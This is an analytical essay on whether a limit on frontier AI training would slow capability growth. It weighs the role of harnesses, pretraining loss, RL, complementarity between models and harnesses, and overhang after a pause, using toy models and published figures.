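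The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the model learns nothing from earlier tries. h1, a harness for proving theorems in Lean, gives the model the checker's errors, has a model summarise what went wrong, and continues from the current draft. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found that extending one attempt this way could cost less than starting afresh on five open Erdős problems. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summary.

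Engineers could also build better checkers during a pause. They designed most of today's tests, compilers and proof tools for people, and agents may need different ones. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, because Lean's library lacks standard results it depends on. If mathematicians added those results, existing models could prove more without any change to their weights. The case that progress would move to harnesses and tools seems strongest where the model already has a fair chance of success and people can make its answers easier to check.

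### Whether a government could ban work on harnesses

The argument also implies that even a stricter plan could not cover harnesses. A basic harness is a few hundred lines of code, an agent's instructions are ordinary text, and a program that searches for better prompts is a standard loop. Satellites that can spot a large data centre can't detect any of this. Testing a harness requires inference, but it takes far less computing power than a frontier training run, so a government could not easily stop harness developers by controlling the supply of chips for training.

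This argument is convincing for a small group that has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on its own machines. No company controls the group's access to the model, so nobody can refuse a request or notice a new harness. A treaty might stop the release of better weights, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

The argument is less convincing for the most widely used harnesses. OpenAI makes Codex and Anthropic makes Claude Code, and a law could require both companies to get approval for a major new version. A company that runs a model on its own servers could also refuse requests from unapproved harnesses. Governments have some control over the digital environment as well. An agent can't use hospital records or move money between banks unless institutions let it, and those institutions are already heavily regulated.

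Such rules would be burdensome and easy to evade. A thorough ban would require officials to inspect or license a great deal of ordinary programming. Whether harnesses can be regulated therefore depends partly on what a liberal democracy would accept, which could change after a serious accident. Restricting what large companies sell would be much easier than restricting what everyone writes, but this would leave plenty of work on harnesses untouched.

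### Whether money and talent would move

A limit on training would speed up harness development only if it brought in people, money or chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Companies were already working on harnesses. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes most of the current activity in AI to progress in general-purpose models and in harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code. Harness capability that was already growing would keep growing during a pause, but that growth cannot be counted as making up for the lost training, because it would have happened anyway.

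The best evidence that effort moves comes from 2024 and 2025, when companies held back from much larger pretraining runs and put their compute into reasoning, which offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that the next big step in pretraining would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

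That shift was large and quick, but it is weak evidence about harnesses because most of the effort went into RL, which the broader plans would also restrict.

The companies were also moving toward better returns. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the shift was not permanent. A legal limit would instead push companies away from the work they would have chosen. A company that divides its budget sensibly stops adding to harnesses once the next dollar would achieve more in training, so a dollar that a limit forces into harnesses should achieve less than it would have in training.

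In the invented example from earlier, deployed capability grows by 10 units a year, of which 6 come from new weights and 4 from everything else. Suppose a complete stop to new weights frees enough money and staff to double the effort on everything else. If doubling the effort doubled the result, growth would be 8 units. But research often has diminishing returns. If the result grew with the square root of effort, growth would be 5.7 units, which is considerably more than the 4 units without the shift but still 43% below the original 10. Restoring the original rate would take more than six times as much effort on everything else as before the stop.

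OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 gives little sign of a rush into harnesses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products and other research continued, so some harness development probably did too. The additional effort that OpenAI described went mainly into security, monitoring and alignment, and it moved safety work into its newly secured research environments first. But a company does not reorganise for a two-week pause, and OpenAI had just had a security emergency. A two-year limit could have different effects, although rules like AI Futures Project's quotas could steer the freed chips toward customers and safety research.

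A longer limit might attract more effort from outside the frontier companies. At present, a start-up that spends a year building an elaborate harness risks having the next model make it unnecessary. Moalla and colleagues found that more attempts, or a newer model in the same simple loop, usually closed any remaining gap with specialised systems. If new models came less often, specialised harnesses would stay useful for longer and be a better investment. But some investors might leave AI altogether, since many are investing in the prospect of much more capable models.

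Computer chips are a partial precedent. When manufacturers could no longer keep raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, they put several processors on each chip. Chips kept improving, but this required growing investment, and software that could not divide its work between processors gained much less. A limit on training might similarly redirect engineers toward improvements in harnesses and tools that help some tasks far more than others.

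### How much growth would remain

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that a government that wants to halt AI progress has to block all its sources, including pretraining, post-training, data and elicitation. This is true almost by definition for a complete halt, but most pacing proposals aim only to slow progress, and blocking the largest source could do that even if the others stayed open. Different kinds of progress also share chips, staff and investment, so a large enough cut in these could slow several kinds at once.

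The argument gives much better reasons to expect some growth than to expect any particular amount. Guthmann returned to the subject in September 2026 with *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asking how much economic and capability growth would be lost over one year, five years or longer if companies stopped or heavily slowed frontier training. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of the question.

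Guthmann describes a case in which everyone has the weights of a model like Fable or Astra. People can still change harnesses, connections between programs, company structures and the way data centres use their chips. They can also keep fine-tuning, and each team might get a hundredth of the original training compute every year.

By Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, that last allowance would come to 3 to 4 million chip-hours per team per year. If the chips were comparable, that would cover about 4,000 to 5,000 RL runs like the one behind the Indian-language model. Capability might well keep growing quickly under such a rule, but a good part of the growth could come from training rather than from harnesses and tools.

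## The case that the pretrained model sets the limit

A harness can only draw on abilities that the model inside it has. Pachocki goes further and treats pretraining as the source of nearly all of those abilities. In the post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, he describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model on a very large amount of data, and then using prompting, fine-tuning or RL to bring out what the model can already do. This last step is elicitation, and on his view a harness would be another form of it.

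If he is right, people who improve harnesses while a limit holds back pretraining are using up a fixed supply of unused ability in today's models. In the invented example, sources other than new weights add 4 units of deployed capability a year. That yearly gain would shrink as the supply ran down, and how soon would depend on how large the supply is now.

### What pretraining loss measures

At each point in a text, a pretrained model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a held-out text of *n* tokens, then

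loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave the right token a 90% probability in one place and 10% in another would have an average loss, or log-perplexity, of about 1.2, the same as if it had given both 30%. Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor because a program can store predictable text in very few bits. A file of 1,000 tokens would shrink to about 179 bytes at GPT-3.5's log-perplexity and about 137 bytes at the level OpenAI reached in 2026.

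The table below lists the loss levels that OpenAI reports and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability of the right token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
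| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model of 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The differences look small because the loss is an average over many easy tokens. Suppose that nineteen tokens in twenty are easy ones, such as closing brackets and repeated names, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predict them equally well. The whole drop of 0.08 would then come from the twentieth token, so the loss on that token would have fallen by 1.6. GPT-4 would give the right token there about five times the probability that GPT-3.5 did. That is a big improvement for a programmer if the token names the variable causing a bug.

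The loss also has a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.6, cutting the loss by 0.05 would remove 16% of GPT-4's avoidable loss, but 31% for a model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects equal cuts in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

Pachocki concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, says that not one person on Earth had predicted it. So the abilities in the table were filled in after they appeared. Someone could have listed the same abilities beside any quantity that moved steadily in one direction over those years, such as the size of OpenAI's payroll.

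The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase because the company relies most on the loss measured there. The loss is therefore a natural measure for a coding agent, but it may be a weak measure of how well a model understands medicine or contract law. Pachocki warns that it measures GPT-2 and GPT-3 poorly because of the data OpenAI trained them on.

### Tricks that end up in the weights

A second argument for the pretrained model's importance is that developers often find a trick using a prompt or harness and later train it into a model, so the prompt or harness no longer has to supply it.

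Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case. In 2022, researchers at Google found that a large language model solved many more maths word problems when the prompt included examples that showed the working. Small models gained little from the same prompt, which is consistent with Pachocki's view that elicitation can only draw out abilities a model already has. By his account, GPT-4 was good enough at this kind of reasoning that OpenAI began to train for it directly, and reasoning models followed.

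Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, even when a user turns the reasoning off. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI found that with reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, still wrote out about twice as much working as the model they took to be its base.

Agents have followed the same pattern a year or two later. In 2025 Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in the interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that RL on language models had finally worked, but that the conclusive evidence came only from competitive programming and mathematics. He said agents that worked for long stretches were taking their "first stumbling steps".

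Sozai's *The capability curve* summarises a talk that an Anthropic product manager gave to developers in London in May 2026. It lists planning before acting as a major reason for Claude's gains in coding, and describes error recovery and the avoidance of repetitive failures as largely solved. A developer who had written a separate planning stage, or a check that stops an agent from repeating a failed command, would have less use for either. The manager advised developers to design applications that pick up the next model's improvements automatically. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells the next model, but Moalla and colleagues found much the same in theorem proving, where a newer model in a simple loop usually caught up with specialised systems.

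A harness trick keeps working even if nobody trains it into a model, though absorption makes the harness's contribution look temporary. If training had stopped in 2022, people could still have pasted worked examples into their prompts. But they would have kept paying for the extra tokens, and they would have missed the much larger gains that came when RL taught models to reason at length.

Absorption also supports Pachocki less than it first appears to, because most of it happens in post-training. Reasoning, for example, moved from the prompt into the weights through RL. This history suggests that a limit on all training would hold harnesses back, but a limit on pretraining alone would still let capabilities move into the weights through post-training.

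### Almost three years of flat loss

The hardest evidence for Pachocki to explain is the flat stretch on his own chart, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Capability rose sharply in the same period. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could complete tasks of 4 minutes, o1 of 40 minutes, GPT-5 of 3 hours and GPT-5.2 of about 6 hours. That is a 90-fold increase in 33 months, or a doubling every five months. METR's staff describe these measurements as extremely noisy, but noise can't account for an increase this large.

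Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a closer comparison when he published his company's loss figures on 4 December. He set them beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
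|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses are so much lower because Anthropic uses different test data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

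Scores for OpenAI's models rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the best pretrained model of the four but scored lower than both reasoning models. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

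### What a limit would have slowed

If, in spring 2023, every government had banned models with a log-perplexity below 0.90 on OpenAI's test, OpenAI could still have released GPT-4o, o1 and o3. It could not have released GPT-4.5, but that would have mattered to few people.

It might also have lost a way to improve smaller models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report from December 2024 that OpenAI was using Orion, the model it later released as GPT-4.5, to write training data for smaller models and judge their output. Anthropic had reportedly finished Claude 3.5 Opus and used it in the same way to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without releasing it. A large pretrained model can make a small one more capable through post-training, and the small model's pretraining loss will not reflect that gain.

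A ban on all new pretraining would have slowed progress more, because GPT-4o would not have existed. Pretraining was still improving while loss stayed flat, since developers used much of their progress in those years to reach a similar loss with smaller, cheaper models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks, and its output cost $15 per million tokens, compared with $75 for Opus.

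Cheap tokens matter a great deal for reasoning models, because they write so many, and for RL, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. OpenAI could probably have taught GPT-4 itself to reason, but the training and every answer would have cost more. The ban would have delayed reasoning models, made them expensive, or both.

A ban on all new training after GPT-4 would have prevented reasoning models, leaving people with GPT-4 and whatever they could build around it.

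Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning combines a change in the weights with more inference compute, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, has tried to separate the two. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model, and asked how much better the reasoning model did when both wrote the same amount.

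On a set of hard maths problems, RL added 6 percentage points when reasoning length was held equal, and longer reasoning added another 28. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 points on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. Ho and Berg had earlier estimated that RL and longer reasoning each contributed about half of the gain.

A ban on training would have allowed longer reasoning, because that happens at inference. But RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so without RL most of the second gain would have been lost too. Neither number involves a harness.

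The share that came from harnesses is harder to estimate, because companies improved models and harnesses together. METR's tasks need an agent that can run code, so better harnesses may well account for some of the 90-fold increase. The only direct evidence mentioned so far comes from 35 successive versions of Qwen Code, all running the same model. Later versions did not fix significantly more bugs than earlier ones. This evidence covers only one harness over a fairly short time, but it gives no reason to credit harnesses with most of the growth.

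### Was the ability already there?

Pachocki would reply that o1 and o3 brought out abilities that GPT-4's generation of pretrained models already contained. This is plausible, but "already contained" is vague. A language model gives some tiny probability to any text, so in a sense even a weak one contains a proof of every theorem. The claim is testable only if it limits the number of attempts. For example, an ability could count as latent if the pretrained model succeeds at least once in a thousand tries.

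RL does need a model that already succeeds some of the time. Xiaomi's run gave the model 16 attempts at each task. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one attempt works and gives the training a success to reinforce. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.16%, and nearly all the computing power spent on that task is wasted. RL can therefore make a rare success common, but it has trouble with a success that never happens. This seems to me the best mechanism anyone could offer for Pachocki's view.

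The pretrained model's abilities do not fix how capable RL can make it, though. A model that has learned easier tasks may begin to succeed occasionally at harder ones, and RL can then reinforce those successes. After enough rounds, it may do things the pretrained model would not have managed in a billion tries. Whether to call that elicitation or new ability is partly a matter of taste, and it matters less to the question of a limit than how far RL can improve the model before a better pretrained one is needed.

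Elicitation took little spending at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. Researchers call this tenfold figure a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement.

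The same analysis explains why RL could not keep delivering gains for so little extra compute. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so developers could multiply post-training compute many times before the total rose much. By one estimate, they were multiplying it by ten every four months. At that rate, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and scaling RL further would then require much more total compute. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument and concludes that the catch-up might cause a one-time shift of less than a year forward in the long-term trend in METR's task lengths.

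Measurements up to the end of 2025 show no sign that the gains available from a single pretrained base were running out. The length of task that models could complete rose from 40 minutes with o1 to 3 hours with GPT-5 eight months later, a doubling time of just under four months. It doubled again in about four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All of these models had the same pretrained base, if SemiAnalysis is right about the GPT-5 series.

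nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, finds that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and then held steady. Anthropic had a similar doubling in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same switch to large-scale RL, arriving a year later. A one-off gain can last quite a while, then. OpenAI returned to better pretraining in 2026, so nobody found out how much was left in the old base.

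### The steep fall of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI.

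At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to Pachocki's next window in two and a half to four months. At the old rate, it would take between one and a half and almost two and a half years. If he is right that new abilities will appear in that window, merely returning pretraining to its earlier pace would delay them by more than a year.

Some of the largest jumps in capability came in the same months, including OpenAI's mathematical results and Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Mythos Preview about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index after two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, was 1 point above the older trend, while Mythos Preview was nearly 6 above it. Anthropic presumably used its latest post-training methods on both, so the obvious candidate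 to explain the difference is a stronger pretrained model in Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's figures fit less well. If each equal drop in loss added a fixed amount of capability, the company's index scores should have shot up in 2026, but they did not accelerate nearly that much. GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or 3.6 points per 0.01 drop in loss. Neither model had reasoning training. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 27.4 points. Even if pretraining accounted for the whole gain, that is only 1.9 points per 0.01 drop.

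Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the gap between OpenAI's loss and capability measures. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most capability tests let a model write thousands before it answers. METR proposed the hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

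Ord suspects, with some reason, that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact of the company's measurements. The held-out data set is small, as OpenAI admits. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress in the middle of the flat stretch. The tokenizer change could not have caused the drop in 2026, which came later, but more training on code that resembles OpenAI's could have.

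Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a little, because it shows that the test works on a model from another company. If the two companies' finished systems turn out to differ a lot in capability, the cause must be something other than pretraining, or a difference in pretraining that this test can't detect.

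### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic measured its loss on other data, so its curve is a better check on Ord's worry. That curve also steepens, but much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost two years later, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model in November. That is about 0.043 a year, a little over twice the earlier rate, compared with seven times at OpenAI. The acceleration therefore looks real, but the test may explain part of its size at OpenAI.

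The more recent Claude models, with the values that 机器之心 reports, give a closer view of how loss and capability move together.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

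Overall, the highest scores come from the models with the lowest loss, as Pachocki would expect, but the pattern is less consistent between individual models. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with hardly any change in loss. Fable 5.2 then gained another 4.8 points, though its loss changed more than five times as much. The August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

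Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 comes close to an experiment, because they went through post-training in the same batch and the main difference between them should be the pretrained model. Fable 5.2 has a loss 0.006 lower and scores 2 points higher. If that rate held over the whole fall of 0.025 from Fable 5 to the November model, better pretraining would explain about 8 of the 16.4 points gained. This is a very rough estimate from two models, and a small error in either score would change it a lot. It is more moderate than either side's answer, but it covers a period when pretraining was improving unusually fast.

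Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as the sole basis for a limit because it leaves out RL.

These curves can't show that lower loss caused the new abilities, because in 2026 the companies were also doing more RL, writing better harnesses and using AI for more of their research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Agents that help with research can improve pretraining and RL in the same month, and then the loss and capability curves would bend at the same time even if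 neither loss nor capability had much effect on the other.

OpenAI or Anthropic could settle much of this by giving one of its pretrained models from 2024 the same post-training as its newest models and running it in its current harness. If the old model performed nearly as well as the new ones, a limit on pretraining would slow the growth of deployed capability very little for some years. If it performed far worse, the result would give Pachocki the evidence that his chart can't.

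## The case that models and harnesses strengthen each other

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful. A tool that sends an agent screenshots of web pages is useful only if the model can read images, so the tool and that ability are complements. A check that stops an agent from repeating a failed command is a substitute for good judgement, because it doesn't help a model that never repeats failed commands.

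The earlier example, with 6 units of growth a year from new weights and 4 from everything else, has no such interaction. If models and harnesses are complements, a limit on training also reduces the 4 units. If they are substitutes, better harnesses make up for some of the growth lost from new models.

*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that once models are capable enough, further gains on long tasks increasingly depend on the design of the system around them. On that view, harnesses matter more now than in 2023 partly because models have improved.

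### A toy model

Suppose that deployed capability *c* depends on the quality of the model, *m*, and the quality of the harness, *h*:

*c* = *m* + *h* + *k*·*m*·*h*

The number *k* sets how strongly the two interact. They are complements if *k* is positive, independent if it is zero and substitutes if it is negative. The values here are invented for illustration. Both *m* and *h* start at 1, and without a limit *m* grows by 1 a year and *h* by 0.5.

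With *k* = 0.5, capability starts at 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and reaches 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5 after a year, a gain of 2.5. If a limit freezes the model at 1, capability reaches only 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 3.25. That is a gain of 0.75, or 30% of the gain without the limit. The table shows the total growth in several cases, with the share of growth without the limit in brackets.

| *k* | Model's growth per year | Harness's growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
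|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 (30%) | 1.5 (27%) | 3.75 (21%) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 (48%) | 2.4 (44%) | 6 (34%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 (65%) | 3.5 (64%) | 10.6 (61%) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 2.5 (33%) |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 (35%) | 0.9 (36%) | 2.25 (41%) |

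When models and harnesses strengthen each other, a limit on training slows the growth of deployed capability more as time passes, because without the limit, each harness improvement would have been applied to a better model than the previous improvement was. The limit slows growth less if developers move effort from training to harnesses, and neither effect stops growth completely.

In the first year, the result depends more on whether effort shifts to the harness than on whether the model and harness are complements. Raising the harness's growth from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of growth that remains when the model is frozen from 30% to 48%, while removing the interaction between model and harness increases it only to 33%. By the fifth year, the two factors matter about equally. Halving the model's growth, which is closer than a freeze to what most pacing proposals intend, leaves well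 over half of the overall growth in place even with strong complementarity.

### When a pause ends

With *k* = 0.5, each extra unit of model quality adds 1 + 0.5*h* to capability. A model that is one unit better therefore adds 1.5 units at the start, when *h* is 1. If the same model arrives after a two-year pause, when *h* has risen to 2, it adds 2 units. If effort shifted to harnesses during the pause and *h* rose to 2.6, it adds 2.3 units. Users would see a bigger jump because engineers had improved the harnesses and tools during the pause.

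The model itself might also improve unusually fast after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines "overhang" as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. It describes two simple possibilities: companies might catch up to where they would have been without the pause, or they might only resume progress at the old rate.

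If they caught up at once after two years, *m* would go from 1 to 3 and capability would double from 4 to 8. Capability would also have reached 8 without a pause, but the last 4 units would have taken more than a year instead of arriving together. If effort had also moved to harnesses, capability would jump from 4.9 to 9.5, higher than if nobody had paused. Karnofsky saw this danger in a partial pause.

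If companies resumed training only at the old rate, capability would rise from 4 to 7 in the year after the pause. The better harness would make this gain of 3 units slightly larger than the 2.5 units gained in the first unlimited year. But without the pause, capability would have reached 11.5 by then, so most of the delay would remain.

AI Impacts expects an outcome between these cases and gives several reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A developer learns from each training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 operations should go better after a year's experience with one of 10^27. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, researchers and useful data, and they help with research. A pause would slow all of these. This help with research has probably become much more important, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the company's use of its own AI.

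The effect on chips is harder to judge. Manufacturers might invest less in new factories and designs if their largest customers stopped training, but people would still want chips to run existing models. The AI Futures Project's quotas would direct more chips to that use, and companies could switch those chips back to training the day the quotas ended. The hardwired pause would leave companies with far fewer chips for catching up, because they could not use its inference-only chips for training.

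A jump also requires the limit to end suddenly. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because a rival country was pulling ahead. AI Impacts suggests that lawmakers plan for this, perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually. A sudden catch-up would leave little time for safety research when models are close to being dangerous, which is probably when that time is most valuable.

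### Do stronger models gain more from a better harness?

Researchers can test the sign of *k* by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same harness improvement and comparing their gains. In the toy model, the stronger model's extra gain is *k* times the difference between the models times the difference between the harnesses.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers little beyond a command line, and OpenCode, a full product with many tools. *StarHarness* (2026) had software improve a harness for GPT-5.4, then ran other models in that harness without changing it further. *HarnessX* (2026) and *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model revise the harness based on each tested model's own attempts, so the tested models did not all receive the same changes.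 The table gives gains in percentage points.

| Experiment | Tasks | Weaker model's gain | Stronger model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Software problems, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3-Max: 6.0 | Qwen3.7-Max: 2.7 |
| *StarHarness* | IT operations, ITBench | GPT-5.4-mini: 46.3 | GPT-5.5: 27.9 |
| *HarnessX* | Simulated household tasks, ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B: 44.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 11.2 |
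| Lin and colleagues | Software problems, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B: 19.3 | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Software problems, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B: 4.4 | Qwen3-235B: 19.3 |

In the first four rows, the weaker model gains more, so model and harness look like substitutes. In an extreme case from *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), an automatic search tried ten new harnesses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8% of the tasks in a command-line benchmark, and none did better.

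*StarHarness* also comes close to testing what happens when a new model arrives after a pause, because it tested GPT-5.5 in a harness built for GPT-5.4. On ITBench, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 added 10.8 points in the original harness but only 3.7 in the improved one. The gains were 14.5 and 4.8 points on a business operations benchmark, where GPT-5.5 also had a higher reasoning setting, and 2.5 and 1.7 points on an office automation benchmark. With a positive *k*, the toy model predicts a larger jump instead.

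Part of the pattern comes from measuring gains in percentage points, because a model that already solves 90% of the tasks can't gain more than 10. On the office automation benchmark, the improved harness added slightly more points for Qwen3.6-27B (27.3) than for the stronger GPT-5.5 (25.3), but it eliminated a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures (63%, compared with 53% of Qwen's). On ITBench, though, the harness helped GPT-5.4-mini more even by this measure, eliminating 69% of its failures compared with 57% of GPT-5.5's.

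The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, and Lin and colleagues looked into why. Their harnesses included skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load when it needs them. Qwen3-32B, the model that most needed help, loaded them only 25% of the time, while strong models did so about 96% of the time. Even when Qwen3-32B loaded a skill, it followed the instructions less and less as the task went on.

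Harder tasks can put even fairly good models in this position. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, often with tens of thousands of lines of code. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better on it in OpenCode than in the simple harness. On the full benchmark, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 2.7 and 0.6 on the bug-fixing tasks. GitTaskBench, whose tasks require an agent to work out its own goal and plan, showed a similar turning point in each model family.

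These results suggest that a harness helps most when a model is good enough to use it but still needs it. How good the model must be depends on the difficulty of the task. If so, *k* is negative for tasks that today's models nearly master and positive for tasks just beyond them. A limit on training would then do little to slow capability growth in routine bug fixing, where better harnesses can bring older models close to newer ones. It would slow growth much more in work like building large programs, where a harness is useful only with a strong model. The evidence that *k* is positive for harder tasks is still thin, since it comes mostly from two model families and two harnesses.

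### Teams of agents

Some harnesses divide a job among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Compute was matched across the 260 combinations, so a team could not outperform a single agent simply by using more compute.

On financial analysis, teams of agents with a central coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, because each step of the task depends on the one before and the agents used up their budget on messages to each other.

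Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the results. The interaction between a single agent's score and the number of agents had a standardized coefficient of −0.236, meaning that adding agents helped less when the single agent was more capable. Adding agents tended to lower performance once one agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This again suggests that better models and more agents are substitutes, and it is evidence against the idea that teams of agents only need smarter models to become useful.

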